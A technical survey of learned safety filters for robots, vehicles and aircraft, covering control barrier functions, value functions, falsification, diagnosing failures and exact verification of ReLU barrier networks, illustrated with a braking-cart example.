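# Adversarial Falsification and Stress-Testing of Learned Safety Filters

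## Safety filters, their certificates and what closed-loop testing adds

A safety filter is a component between the controller of a robot, vehicle or aircraft and its motors. It passes safe commands and changes those that would lead to harm. In a learned safety filter, a trained neural network identifies the safe states or supplies the emergency manoeuvre. Such filters often come with a certificate, which is a function or proof that guarantees safety if its stated conditions and assumptions hold. Adversarial falsification tries to make the complete system fail, even when the filter has a certificate. A search program, or a second network trained as an opponent, looks for starting positions, gusts, pushes or movements of other road users that cause a crash despite the filter.

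Some aircraft already fly with safety filters that have no learned components. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a May 2016 incident in which an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. That manoeuvre is fixed, and simple enough for engineers to check in advance. Learned filters lack this simplicity, but they are meant to cover machines whose safe states nobody can write down by hand.

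### The closed loop, and a cart that has to stop

A safety filter works in a closed loop with a nominal controller and a plant, which is the machine and the physics that moves it. The nominal controller does the task, and may be a human pilot, a conventional program or another neural network. A disturbance is any influence on the motion that the controller does not choose, such as wind, a push, a worn motor or the driver in the next lane. Many times a second, the controller reads the state x and proposes a command u_nom, which the filter passes or replaces. The resulting command u and the disturbance move the plant to a new state, which the controller and the filter then read.

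A cart rolls towards a wall. Its state consists of the gap d to the wall in metres and its speed v towards the wall in metres per second. The command u is an acceleration, which the motor and brakes limit to between −5 and +5 m/s². The cart fails if d drops below zero. Checking the gap alone is not enough, because a cart 5 m from the wall at 10 m/s has not failed yet but needs 10 m to stop. *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field by Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), distinguishes the constraint set, which contains every state that is not itself a failure, from a safe set, which contains only states from which the controller can avoid failure for all future time.

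Full braking from speed v takes a distance of v²/(2 × 5), so the cart's exact safe set consists of the states where

h(d, v) = d − v²/10

is zero or more. (If the cart stands still or rolls away from the wall, h is simply d.) At d = 10 m and v = 10 m/s, h is 0 and only full braking is safe. Any gentler command, even for a moment, makes the collision inevitable.

A set is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it. The cart's safe set is forward invariant under full braking, because the gap shrinks exactly as fast as the stopping distance and h stays constant. The same set is not forward invariant when the cart moves at constant speed. Forward invariance is therefore a property of the closed loop, and Hobbs and colleagues point out that it is undefined without a controller. To tell whether the cart will stay in the safe region, one must know which commands will reach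 the motors as well as where the region's boundary lies.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, or CBF, generalises the cart's h. Write the plant as ẋ = f(x) + G(x)u, where f is the motion without any command and G is the effect of the command. A function h is a CBF if, at every state where h(x) ≥ 0, some allowed command u satisfies

∇h(x) · (f(x) + G(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The left side is the rate at which h changes along the motion. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, often just a positive constant times h. Far inside the safe set h may fall quickly, near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all. The filter looks for the allowed command closest to the proposed one that respects this limit:

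minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² over allowed u, subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + G(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

Because the constraint is linear in u, this is a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that a computer can solve in every control cycle.

For the cart, h changes at the rate −v(1 + u/5). With α(h) = h the constraint becomes u ≤ 5(h/v − 1), which gives the following limits at 10 m/s.

| Gap d | h | Largest command the filter allows |
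|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 | +5 m/s² (no restriction) |
| 20 m | 10 | 0 (hold speed, no acceleration) |
| 15 m | 5 | −2.5 m/s² (half braking) |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

α determines how early the filter intervenes. With α(h) = 2h, the cart could hold its speed until the gap was 15 m, but would then have to brake harder.

The guarantee rests on two conditions, which Hobbs and colleagues list separately. Every command that satisfies the constraint must keep the state inside the set, and at every state in the set the actuators must be able to deliver such a command. The cart's h meets both conditions, since full braking always holds h steady. The naive choice h = d does not meet both, because its rate of change is −v, so the brake does not appear in the constraint and the optimiser's choice of command cannot affect whether the constraint is satisfied.

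### Value functions and the Simplex switch

A filter can also work from a safety value function V(x), the worst future safety margin from state x when the controller plays its best against the worst disturbance. Let m(x) be the margin now (for the cart, the gap d), w the disturbance and x′ the next state. Working backwards from a final step H, where V_H(x) = m(x), one computes

V_k(x) = min{ m(x), max over u of min over w of V_{k+1}(x′) }.

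The value V is the smaller of the present margin and the best margin the controller can still secure later. Repeating the step until V stops changing gives the value for an unlimited future, and the states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the largest possible safe set. The filter passes the nominal command if V at the next state is at least zero under the worst disturbance. Otherwise it switches to the backup policy, which picks the command that maximises V.

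Without disturbances the cart's V equals its h, because d − v²/10 is the closest the cart comes to the wall under full braking. More generally, a value function that is smooth enough is itself a valid CBF, as Hsu and colleagues note. Suppose a slippery floor can take 1 m/s² off the braking. The value becomes d − v²/8, which is −2.5 at 10 m and 10 m/s, and the cart hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s with its brakes fully on. Only the assumed bound on the disturbance has changed, so a certificate computed for the dry floor does not guarantee safety on the slippery one.

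The Simplex architecture is the older and more general form of this handover. A decision module switches from an untrusted controller to a trusted backup when safety is at risk. In the simplest version that Hobbs and colleagues give, the module predicts the plant's state one control cycle ahead under the proposed command. It passes the command if that state lies in the safe set and otherwise applies the backup. If the cart is at d = 11 m and v = 10 m/s and the cycle is 0.1 s, holding speed leads to d = 10 and h = 0, so the module passes that command. Full acceleration leads to d = 9.975 and v = 10.5, where h is about −1.05, so the module brakes instead. The safe set does not need an explicit formula. The F-16 system, for example, predicts the path of its recovery manoeuvre and intervenes when that path, with a buffer, meets the terrain.

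Near the boundary, a CBF filter blends in gradually, whereas a switch can flip back and forth between controllers if the nominal one keeps pushing outwards. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, lists several requirements that the cart's algebra leaves out. Safe switching needs a justified region from which recovery is possible, enough lead time for sensing and switching delays, and rules for handing control back. Optimisation filters need fresh state estimates and a fallback for when the optimiser finds no solution.

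### When the barrier is a neural network

Nobody has a formula like d − v²/10 for a walking robot. Computing V on a grid is exact up to numerical error, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six. Neural networks are appealing because they can represent h or V without a grid.

Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, describe how the training usually goes. The designer draws N random states x_1, …, x_N and writes each condition on the certificate as a quantity c_i(x) that is positive where the condition fails. The network's parameters then move so as to reduce the loss

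Σ_i (a_i/N) Σ_j max(c_i(x_j), 0),

where the a_i are weights. The loss is zero when every condition holds at every sampled state. The definition of a CBF, however, concerns every state in the set, and the loss is silent about the states in between. As Dawson and colleagues put it, "zero empirical loss does not guarantee that the certificate is valid"; it is statistical evidence only. How much evidence depends heavily on dimension. In their introductory example, a pendulum with two state variables, they use 10,000 points, as many as a grid of 100 by 100. Spread over twelve state variables, the same 10,000 points amount to about two per axis.

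A small error between samples can make the filter fail even at a state where the network gets the value of h right. Suppose the network's value is correct for the cart at 10 m and 10 m/s, but its slope is wrong. The true h falls by 2 for each extra metre per second. If the network's slope is −2.5, the filter's constraint is −10 − 2.5u ≥ 0, which braking at 4 m/s² satisfies. The cart needs to brake at 5 m/s², so it leaves the true safe set at once, and no later correction can save it. If the network's slope is −1.5, the constraint requires braking at 6.7 m/s², which is more than the cart can achieve, so the optimiser returns no command.

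In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured how often this matters. In their test problem, one aircraft avoids another, and they used a version with three state variables and an equivalent one with six. The problem is small enough to solve on a grid, so they could start every run from a state known to be safe. They trained value functions in several ways and used each as a switching filter. DeepReach fits a network to the equation for V at sampled states, and MADR adds examples from simulated runs with an adversarial disturbance. Their own method, ConDR, biases errors towards caution. The pursuing aircraft either steered straight at the other or followed a stronger policy taken from a learned value function.

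| Version | Filter | Sampled states that violate the value-function condition | Collisions, simple pursuit | Collisions, stronger opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 variables | None | – | 17.8% | 21.5% |
| | DeepReach | 25% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| | MADR | 49% | 9.0% | 17.2% |
| | ConDR | 1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| 6 variables | None | – | 14.0% | 16.0% |
| | DeepReach | 52% | 3.4% | 9.8% |
| | MADR | 50% | 4.8% | 11.3% |
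| | ConDR | 3% | 2.1% | 7.8% |

With an exact value function and a prompt switch, all the collision rates would be close to zero. Every filter reduces collisions, but the quality of its certificate is a poor predictor of the size of the reduction. In the version with three variables, DeepReach's network labelled only 0.2% of the unsafe states as safe, yet the aircraft still collided in more than 4% of runs with its filter. One likely reason is that a nominal controller on a collision course takes the system to the boundary of the safe set, where the network makes its mistakes. In the version with six variables, ConDR cut the share of violating states from DeepReach's 52% to 3%, but collisions against the stronger opponent fell only from 9.8% to 7.8%. Some of the remaining collisions probably have causes other than a misplaced boundary. The override command comes from the network's gradient,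 which can be wrong even where the boundary is right, and the filter acts only once the learned value has reached zero.

### Training, verifying and falsifying

Discussions of learned filters often conflate training, verification and falsification. Training produces a candidate certificate, and a low final loss reflects only the sampled states. Verification is an attempt to prove that the certificate's conditions hold at every state in a region, for a given mathematical model of the plant. Falsification is a search for an initial state and an input sequence that make the closed-loop system violate its specification, and it can be done without examining the certificate.

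Hobbs and colleagues define verification broadly, as any activity that determines whether a system meets its requirements, which would include testing. The narrower sense, which covers only proof, is more useful here because a proof about a certificate and a search through trajectories fail in different ways. A proof covers infinitely many states at once, but only for the model and the disturbances it assumes. A search can run on a detailed simulator or on the hardware, with the delays and sensor errors that the model leaves out. Any failing run it finds is a counterexample to the safety of the system under test. If it finds none, the strength of the evidence for safety depends on how thorough the search was. For example, ConDR's filter had no collisions against simple pursuit in the three-variable problem, over 400 starts for each of five trained networks, but the stronger opponent did cause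 collisions.

*ShieldNN* (Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues, 2020) builds its filter in unusually distinct steps. It proposes a family of candidate barriers for a car that must avoid a stationary disk, runs an algorithm that checks whether a given member of the family really is a barrier, and only then constructs the neural filter, largely from straight-line segments that stay within the proven range of safe steering angles. The resulting theorem covers the kinematic bicycle model, which treats the car as two wheels on a rod and lets the steering angle change instantly. In tests on a simulated car in CARLA, a driving simulator, with pedestrians as obstacles, the filter reduced collisions by between 99.4% and 100%. The collisions that remained in the 99.4% case do not contradict the theorem, because the simulated car is not a bicycle model.

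Other assumptions can also fail. *Not an Accident* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used only ordinary task requests to cause collisions despite each of seven optimisation-based filters for humanoid robots. The requests steered the robot to states where no command satisfied the constraints or where the filter's parameters did not suit the task.

Falsification grew out of testing hybrid control systems, such as automatic gearboxes and autopilots, which combine continuous motion with discrete changes of mode. For most classes of such systems, no algorithm can decide in general whether a bad state is reachable, so engineers ran simulations and let an optimiser choose the inputs. They often wrote the requirement in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language whose robustness score is negative when a run violates the requirement, and had the optimiser minimise that score. This approach suits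 learned filters well. A switching filter turns an otherwise smooth plant into a hybrid system, as Hobbs and colleagues observe. And while proofs about a neural certificate become harder as the network grows, a falsifier only has to simulate the closed loop and check each run for violations.

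## What a failing trajectory proves about a certificate

A certificate is a conditional. It guarantees that no trajectory is unsafe if a list of assumptions holds, so a crash in testing shows that something has gone wrong without showing what. For the cart with gap d, speed v and barrier h = d − v²/10, the assumptions are:

- Model: the gap shrinks at rate v, and the speed changes at exactly the commanded rate u.
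- Disturbance bound: nothing else pushes the cart.
- Control limits: the brakes deliver 5 m/s² whenever the filter commands it.
- Sampling rate: the filter acts continuously and without delay.
- State knowledge: the filter receives the true d and v.
- Starting set: the run begins where h ≥ 0.

Published theorems have the same form, and their assumptions are easy to overlook. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) states one for barriers whose first derivative does not contain the command. If the controller satisfies the barrier constraint throughout the safe set and responds to the state without jumps, and the system starts in a particular subset, h stays nonnegative forever. The theorem's definition of a barrier allows u to be any real number, so it assumes unlimited braking. Under that definition, the gap itself, h = d, counts as a barrier for the cart. With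 the filter's two decay constants set to 1, the constraint is u ≤ d − 2v, and the cart may start anywhere with v ≤ d. At 20 m and 20 m/s, the constraint requires braking at 20 m/s² or more. The theorem is correct, but a cart that can brake at only 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop from that speed, so h would become negative.

A certificate guarantees that every run meets the specification if the certificate's conditions hold at every state in the safe set and its assumptions are true. A run that violates the specification therefore proves that the conditions fail somewhere in the safe set or that an assumption is false. It helps to treat the assumption that the software and hardware carry out the mathematics as written separately from the others, because fixing a programming error is different from accounting for a gust of wind. A system can also meet the specification on every run and still do damage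 that the specification doesn't cover.

### Four ways for the cart to fail

Suppose training produced the barrier d − v²/12. At 9 m from the wall and 10 m/s, the barrier equals 0.67, so the filter treats the state as safe, but the cart needs 10 m to stop. Even with full braking from the first instant, it reaches the wall at 3.2 m/s. All the assumptions held during this run, so C must be false, which refutes the certificate.

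The certificate's condition may hold at the starting state and fail later in the trajectory. Under full braking, the learned barrier falls at a rate of v/6, which is 1.67 per second at 10 m/s. If α is the identity, the condition allows a fall of only 0.67 per second, so it fails immediately. If α is three times the barrier's value, the condition allows 2 per second, so full braking satisfies it at the start but violates it a tenth of a second later. The barrier is still falling when it reaches zero after 0.45 s, and no choice of α permits any fall there.

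With the exact barrier, a cart that starts 10 m from the wall at 10 m/s has h = 0, and the filter brakes fully. An unmodelled push of 1 m/s² towards the wall has the same effect as the slippery floor in the earlier example. The cart now needs 12.5 m to stop, so it crashes. The CBF condition still holds at every state in the safe set for the model without a push, so the crash shows only that the no-push assumption was violated.

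Some crashes that follow a broken assumption are still avoidable. From 13 m, immediate full braking would stop the cart despite the push. A CBF filter with α(h) = h, designed without accounting for the push, initially requires braking at only 3.5 m/s². If the nominal controller keeps commanding full acceleration, h reaches zero while the cart is still moving at more than 6 m/s. Even with full braking from then on, the cart hits the wall at nearly 3 m/s.

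An implementation that differs from the mathematics can cause a crash without any push. Suppose a switching filter leaves the cart alone until h reaches zero and then brakes fully. If its command takes effect at once, a cart moving at a steady 10 m/s starts braking at 10 m and stops at the wall. If 0.1 s passes between the measurement and the braking, the cart travels another metre first, starts braking at 9 m and hits the wall at 3.2 m/s. Once braking starts, this trajectory is identical to the one that refuted the learned barrier, so the cart's path under braking is not enough to tell whether the certificate was wrong or the command was late.

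The delay is an implementation error if the proof specifies a reaction time of 0.05 s and the computer takes 0.1 s. If the proof doesn't specify a reaction time, the delay violates an unstated assumption.

In the last example, the cart carries a pole that sticks out half a metre beyond its bumper. With the exact barrier, no push and no delay, the cart brakes from 10 m and stops with d = 0, but the pole hits the wall at 2.2 m/s when d is 0.5 m. The gap never becomes negative, so a search that measures safety by the gap would classify this run as safe.

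Choi and colleagues analyse a subtler case, in which the filter itself causes the harm. A barrier may let part of the plant's motion, called the internal state, grow without limit. Take two variables with ẏ = u and ż = z + y, and a filter that keeps y at or above zero. Without the filter, a controller can bring a positive z back down by making y negative. With the filter, a positive z grows at least as fast as e^t, so from 0.01 it passes 10 within seven seconds, although the barrier constraint holds throughout. They derive conditions that rule this out, mainly that a nonnegative input must be enough to stabilise the internal state.

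### A procedure for sorting failures

An engineer who has found a failing run can sort it as follows.

1. Replay the run from the same start with the same inputs. In simulation, repeat it with a smaller time step. If the crash disappears, numerical error in the simulator probably caused it. On hardware, friction and battery charge vary between runs, so repeat the test several times.
2. Check that the run began in the certified set. Otherwise the certificate guaranteed nothing about it.
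3. Check each assumption along the run. Subtract the motion that the model predicts from the recorded motion, which leaves the disturbance. Compare the commands with the actuator limits, the time stamps with the assumed sampling period, and the filter's state estimate with the true state.
4. Recompute the filter's commands from the logged estimates with a separate program, and compare them with the commands that reached the motors.
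5. Evaluate the certificate's condition at each state until the run leaves the safe set. For a CBF, find the largest value of ∇h · (f + Gu) + α(h) over the allowed commands. If it is negative at any state, the certificate is wrong there. (Networks with kinks have no gradient at some states and need a more general condition.)
6. Correct one suspected fault at a time and rerun. If the crash persists without the push, the push does not explain it.

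For the cart, the checks give a different pattern in each case:

| Failure | Unexplained acceleration | Delay before braking | Certificate's condition inside the set | Gap below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned barrier d − v²/12 | None | None | Fails | Yes |
| Unmodelled push | 1 m/s² | None | Holds | Yes |
| Late command | None | 0.1 s | Holds | Yes |
| Projecting pole | None | None | Holds | No |

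Several faults can occur together in a real run. Even if the condition in step 5 fails, the certificate's error may not have caused the crash. In the tests by Givens and colleagues, DeepReach's network violated the condition at many states, yet the aircraft avoided a collision in most runs with its filter. Rerunning with a corrected certificate, if one exists, tests the cause more directly. If a run violates the specification but passes every check, the proof contains an error or depends on an unlisted assumption.

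In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) automate part of this work. They used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that cars following the distance rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety do not collide with a car ahead or an oncoming car in the same lane. The tool ModelPlex turns the formal model behind such a proof into a monitor, a formula that takes two successive recorded states and is true only if the model permits the step between them. In one simulated test, a faulty controller let the rear car accelerate for one time step too long. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, when braking would still have prevented the collision. An alarm before a crash therefore suggests a fault in the implementation, while a crash with no prior alarm suggests a fault in the formal model, because the model allowed every step that led to it.

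The second diagnosis is meant for models without a finished proof. Once the proof is complete, a crash without an alarm should be impossible, provided the monitor checks both the motion and the control decisions. Strauss and Mitsch's example formula covers only the control decisions. Such a monitor on the cart would give no alarm during the push, because the filter's decision to brake was correct.

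They also compile the model into Python, with a proof that the program can reach only states that the model can reach. A crash in the compiled program is therefore also a counterexample to the model. But the proof treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers, so rounding could still make the program and the model differ.

### Tests that some controller could pass

A search that can choose any start and disturbance will find crashes that no controller could have prevented, such as when a slow car cuts in directly in front of a fast one. Chou, Sahin and colleagues (2018), in *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases*, keep only failures where safety was provably possible. They first compute a controlled invariant set, from which some controller can stay safe against every disturbance in the model. They then start the tests on the boundary of this set, where safety is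 possible but difficult. For the cart, this means choosing a speed and solving h = 0 for the gap, which gives starts such as a 1.6 m gap at 4 m/s and a 10 m gap at 10 m/s.

The method chooses disturbances by solving the dual game, which works backwards from the unsafe states to find the set from which the disturbance can force a failure whatever the controller does. A run that starts in the invariant set is outside this losing set, so the disturbance can force a failure only after the controller makes a mistake. Until then, the disturbance follows simple rules, such as maximum braking by the car in front. Once the state enters the losing set, the dual game's strategy guarantees a failure. Both sets may be conservative approximations, which leaves a band of starting states that the method cannot classify.

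Chou and colleagues tried this on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead, and on lane keeping. They tested several textbook controllers and an open-source driving package from Comma AI. In the package's cruise control tests, the car it controlled never crashed, but it often violated the other limits, which include a minimum gap of 4 m and a minimum time headway of 1.7 s.

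| Behaviour of the car ahead | Runs with a violation, starts inside the set | Runs with a violation, starts on the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| No generated disturbance | 15% | 44% |
| Maximum braking | 29% | 48% |
| Dual game with a heuristic | 29% | 48% |
| Approaches the desired cruising speed | 43% | 56% |

The package consistently did worse when started at the boundary, but not every controller did. When the car ahead braked, some of the textbook controllers crashed more often from the interior. One, which combines proportional and integral feedback, crashed in 43% of runs from the interior and 32% from the boundary. With more room ahead, it accelerated towards its target speed and then approached a slow car too fast. A tester who samples only the boundary would underestimate such failures, which take time to develop.

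In lane keeping, the unmodified Comma AI software left the lane in every run against the dual game and its heuristic. After Chou and colleagues changed one equation of the software's internal vehicle model to suit their simulation, it left the lane in 3.8% of runs from boundary starts. Much of the original failure rate therefore probably came from a mismatch between that internal model and the simulated car. They caution that their interface may not reflect how the software performs on a real car.

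The proof that safety was possible depends on the model's assumptions. In the cruise control model, the car ahead never brakes harder than 0.97 m/s², while the following car can brake at about 2.9 m/s². The model excludes an emergency stop by the car ahead, so a test that can be passed from a given starting state in the model may not be passable in traffic. Within the model, Chou and colleagues can also produce a controller that would have passed, by using the invariant set as a supervisor that overrides any command that would take the system outside the set. In their example runs, the supervisor prevents the violations.

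They compared their method with S-TaLiRo, a general falsification tool that searches for violations by simulated annealing. With 100 simulations per attempt, S-TaLiRo found a violation by the Comma AI software in 68% of attempts, but the violating run started in the invariant set in only 51% of attempts. A quarter of its successes therefore came without a proof that another controller could have avoided the violation. When S-TaLiRo had to start on the boundary, it succeeded in 58% of attempts, slightly more often than the dual game. It was also faster on 111 starts from the losing set, finding all the failures in 43 seconds, compared with 170 seconds for the dual game. Synthesis adds the proof that a failure was avoidable, but a general tool can do the search.

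Tests of this kind are better suited to evaluating controllers than learned certificates. With a gap of 9 m and a speed of 10 m/s, no controller can save the cart. A rule that keeps only passable tests discards this start, even though this start refutes the barrier d − v²/12. To attack the certificate, a tester should look for states that lie in both the learned safe set and the losing set of the dual game. At 10 m/s, these are the gaps from 8.3 m up to 10 m. This is difficult because nobody can compute the exact sets for the machines that often need learned filters most.

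### Failures under imperfect sensing

Sensor errors make it harder to tell whether a failure was avoidable. *Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections* (Yang and Ozay, 2021) distinguishes generic failures, which no controller could have prevented from the same starting state, from controller-specific ones. It excludes every starting state from which the disturbance can make even a controller with perfect sensors fail. From the remaining states, sensor noise has to contribute to the failure.

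Even then, the failure does not prove that a better controller exists. In one of their examples, safety requires different commands in states 3 and 4, but the sensors can confuse the two states. A controller with perfect sensors could stay safe starting from either state. With the actual sensors, every controller fails from at least one of them, so repairing the failure in state 3 creates one in state 4, and avoiding both requires a better sensor.

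Their search works backwards from the losing set. At each step it looks for a sensor reading at which every command could lead to failure, given some true state consistent with the reading and some allowed disturbance. It then queries the controller at that reading and computes the states from which the controller's actual response leads to failure. The search repeats these steps until it reaches the permitted starting states. The amount of computation needed for the sets depends on the plant, not the controller, so the method can test neural network controllers as black boxes. One version handles plants with ten state variables.

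However, the method requires controllers without memory, so it cannot test a filter whose switch has a timer. It can also miss failures, so a search that finds none does not verify the system.

### Tests built from barrier functions

Akella, Ahmadi and colleagues (2023), in *Barrier-Based Test Synthesis for Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Timed Reach-Avoid Specifications*, use barriers to choose tests that change as the robot moves. The robot has to reach a goal, possibly within a time limit, while avoiding obstacles. One function, h_F, is nonnegative at the goal, and for each obstacle j a barrier h_j is nonnegative at a safe distance from it. The difficulty of an obstacle arrangement p at state x is

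M(x, p) = max over u of ḣ_F(x, p, u), subject to ḣ_j(x, p, u) ≥ −α_j(h_j(x, p)) for every j.

M is the fastest progress towards the goal that the safety constraints allow. If no command satisfies the constraints, M takes a fixed value no higher than any other value it can take. The tester uses the arrangement with the smallest M and updates it as the robot moves. The calculation needs a model of the robot, but not its controller.

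Akella and colleagues prove that a hardest arrangement always exists. They call such a test realizable because the tester can set it up, even if no robot can pass it. In their simulated examples, the hardest arrangement puts the obstacle on top of a wheeled robot or, in a grid world, on top of the goal. For the cart, the equivalent would be a wall that appears at its bumper. Akella and colleagues therefore add constraints to exclude these trivial cases, but this does not prove that a robot can pass the remaining tests.

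In two runs of a constrained version, a four-legged robot faced two moving obstacles that could occupy only the corners of the grid cell around it. About 20 seconds into a run, the robot tried to cut a corner and an obstacle moved to block it. The robot reacted slowly, and its distance from the obstacle briefly fell below the required 0.3 m.

This failure probably belongs under broken assumptions, one of the four readings. The test's model treats the robot as a point that instantly adopts any commanded velocity up to 5 m/s along each axis, which a walking robot cannot do. The run shows that the robot and its controller violated the requirement, but not that another controller could have met it. Each test is also guaranteed to be the hardest only at its own moment, and Akella and colleagues acknowledge that a series of such tests need not be the hardest series overall.

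### Whether failures outside the assumptions count

If a tester pushes the cart and it crashes, the designer can correctly answer that the certificate excluded pushes and is still valid. There are practical reasons to accept this answer. A certificate needs some bound because no filter is safe against everything. For example, a push of 5 m/s² cancels the cart's brakes, and then no starting distance is enough. Stating the bound lets other people check it. The proof also reduces a question about infinitely many trajectories to a few measurable quantities, such as the strongest push and the longest delay.

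The opposing view is that a certificate whose assumptions fail in use is uninformative. A proof that the cart can stop on a dry floor remains valid in a warehouse where the floor is always wet, but it does not help predict crashes there. Designers may also choose assumptions because they keep the proof manageable. Strauss and Mitsch observe that more realistic models often take more effort to verify. For example, adding tyre friction would leave their equations of motion without closed-form solutions.

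Defenders can reply that the designer can widen the bound. If the certificate allows for pushes of up to w, the barrier becomes d − v²/(2(5 − w)), and at 10 m/s the cart needs a gap of 12.5 m for w = 1, 16.7 m for w = 2 and 50 m for w = 4. A cart that needs 50 m of clear floor is of little use in most warehouses, so the designer has to compromise. Critics can take this as support for their view, because the cart's safety in operation then depends on the choice of w, and the proof provides no evidence for that choice.

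Another defence is to monitor the assumptions during operation and intervene when one fails. This works if enough time remains, as it did in the simulated test by Strauss and Mitsch, where the fault was in the controller and the brakes still had their full effect. Monitoring does not help the cart at 10 m and 10 m/s, because the filter is already braking fully when the push begins. A monitor is useful only if the system keeps some margin beyond what the certificate requires.

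Both sides accept the logic but disagree about who has to show that the assumptions hold, which matters most where violations are frequent or large. Testers can provide evidence on this by searching for crashes both within and beyond the assumptions. A single reproducible crash within the assumptions refutes the certificate or exposes an error in its implementation. When testers search beyond the assumptions, the useful result is the smallest violation that causes a crash. If the cart is moving at 10 m/s and immediately brakes fully, any push causes a crash from 10 m, but the push must exceed 1 m/s² from 12.5 m and 2.5 m/s² from 20 m. The warehouse's operator can compare these figures with the pushes that occur there.

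## Computer checks of the certificate itself

Testers can look for errors in a barrier without running the system. By Nagumo's theorem, a set of safe states is forward invariant if the motion at every state on its boundary points inwards or along the boundary. A computer therefore has to check the direction of motion only at states where h = 0, instead of following endless trajectories. It also has to confirm that the set contains no failure states.

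Many barrier networks consist of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as the same neurons are active, the network's output is a linear function, w · x + b. The network therefore divides the state space into flat-sided regions, and its boundary is flat within each region it crosses.

### Two networks for the cart

Under full braking, the cart's gap d changes at the rate −v and its speed v at the rate −5. Suppose training has produced this network, for speeds from 0 to 10 m/s:

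h_A = d − v/2 − max(0, v − 5).

One ReLU neuron switches on at 5 m/s, which splits the plane of gap and speed into two regions. In the slower region w = (1, −1/2), so h_A changes at the rate −v + 5/2. In the faster region w = (1, −3/2), and the rate is −v + 15/2. A second network, h_B = d − v − max(0, v − 5), has the same two regions but steeper slopes in v.

| Piece of the boundary | Rate of change of h_A | Lowest value | Rate of change of h_B | Lowest value |
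|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 m/s | 2.5 − v | −2.5 | 5 − v | 0 |
| 5 to 10 m/s | 7.5 − v | −2.5 | 10 − v | 0 |

The test refutes h_A. For example, the state with a gap of 2 m and a speed of 4 m/s lies on its boundary, and h_A falls at 1.5 per second there even with the brakes fully on. The same test proves that h_B is valid. Each rate is linear in v, so its lowest value lies at an end of the piece, and two numbers are enough to check infinitely many boundary states. But h_B is cautious, because at 10 m/s it requires a gap of 15 m though 10 m would be enough.

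### Why corners need their own test

At the corner between two pieces, h has no single gradient, so the usual CBF condition has no meaning there. Corners make up a vanishingly small part of the boundary, and random samples practically never land on one. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, show with an example that ignoring them is unsafe. Their plant is

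ẋ₁ = x₁ + u, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 5x₂,

with no limit on u, and their barrier is 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, whose safe set is a diamond. On each of the four sides, u affects the barrier's rate of change, so some command always satisfies the condition. Near the top corner, at (0, 1), the two sides make incompatible demands. Just to the right of the corner u must be about −5 or lower, and just to the left it must be about 5 or higher. At the corner itself x₂ rises at a rate of 5 whatever the command. In fact, x₂ rises from every state in the diamond where it exceeds 0.2, so every trajectory that starts in the top third or so of the diamond's area eventually leaves it.

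The exact condition of Zhang and colleagues covers corners as well as flat pieces. At each boundary state x, there must be at least one adjoining region i and one allowed command u such that

w_i · (f(x) + G(x)u) ≥ 0

and the motion does not leave region i. Their program first divides the state space into small boxes and computes bounds on the network's output in each, which shows where the boundary may lie. It then lists the regions in those boxes and all the ways in which they meet, and solves an optimisation problem for each.

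Four barriers were checked for overlap with the failure states. The two fully trained barriers passed. The other two, whose training stopped after three and five epochs (passes through the training data), failed because their boundaries cut through the unsafe region. Every barrier that went on to the invariance test passed it. For a network with two inputs and 64 neurons, the program took 2 seconds, while dReal and Z3, general solvers for logical formulas with arithmetic, had not finished after three hours. The hardest case was one spacecraft approaching another, with six state variables and three layers of 32 neurons. Its boundary ran through 207,405 regions, and the check took almost four hours.

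A check of a filter also has to test whether at least one allowed command satisfies the barrier condition, rather than testing only the nominal controller's command. In a problem where an aircraft must avoid a tree trunk, dReal rejected a barrier because the nominal controller's steering would make the barrier's value fall at a rate of 1.30 at one state. Without any steering, the value would have risen slightly. The alarm was false because the filter would have replaced the nominal command at that state.

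### Making the exact test faster

How much computation the check takes depends mostly on the number of regions on the boundary. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reduces this number during training. It groups the training states near the boundary into clusters and adds a penalty when two states in a cluster activate different neurons. For the spacecraft problem with four layers of eight neurons, the strongest penalty cut the number of boundary regions from over 6,000 to 627, and the barrier still covered the same share of the safe region. In one of the aircraft problems, the penalty reduced coverage by about 6%.

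SEEV also avoids dividing up the whole state space. It finds one boundary region on a line between a safe and an unsafe state, then switches one neuron at a time to find the neighbours. In each region it tries simple sufficient conditions first and solves the harder problem only if they fail. SEEV checked a spacecraft barrier with 4,918 boundary regions in 60 seconds, compared with 299 seconds for the 2023 method. On a system with eight state variables, SEEV took at most 22 seconds, while the older method had not finished after three hours.

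For systems without a control input, Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, prove a simpler condition. The safe set is forward invariant if and only if, in every region i that contains a piece of the boundary,

w_i · f(x) ≥ 0 at every boundary state x in the region.

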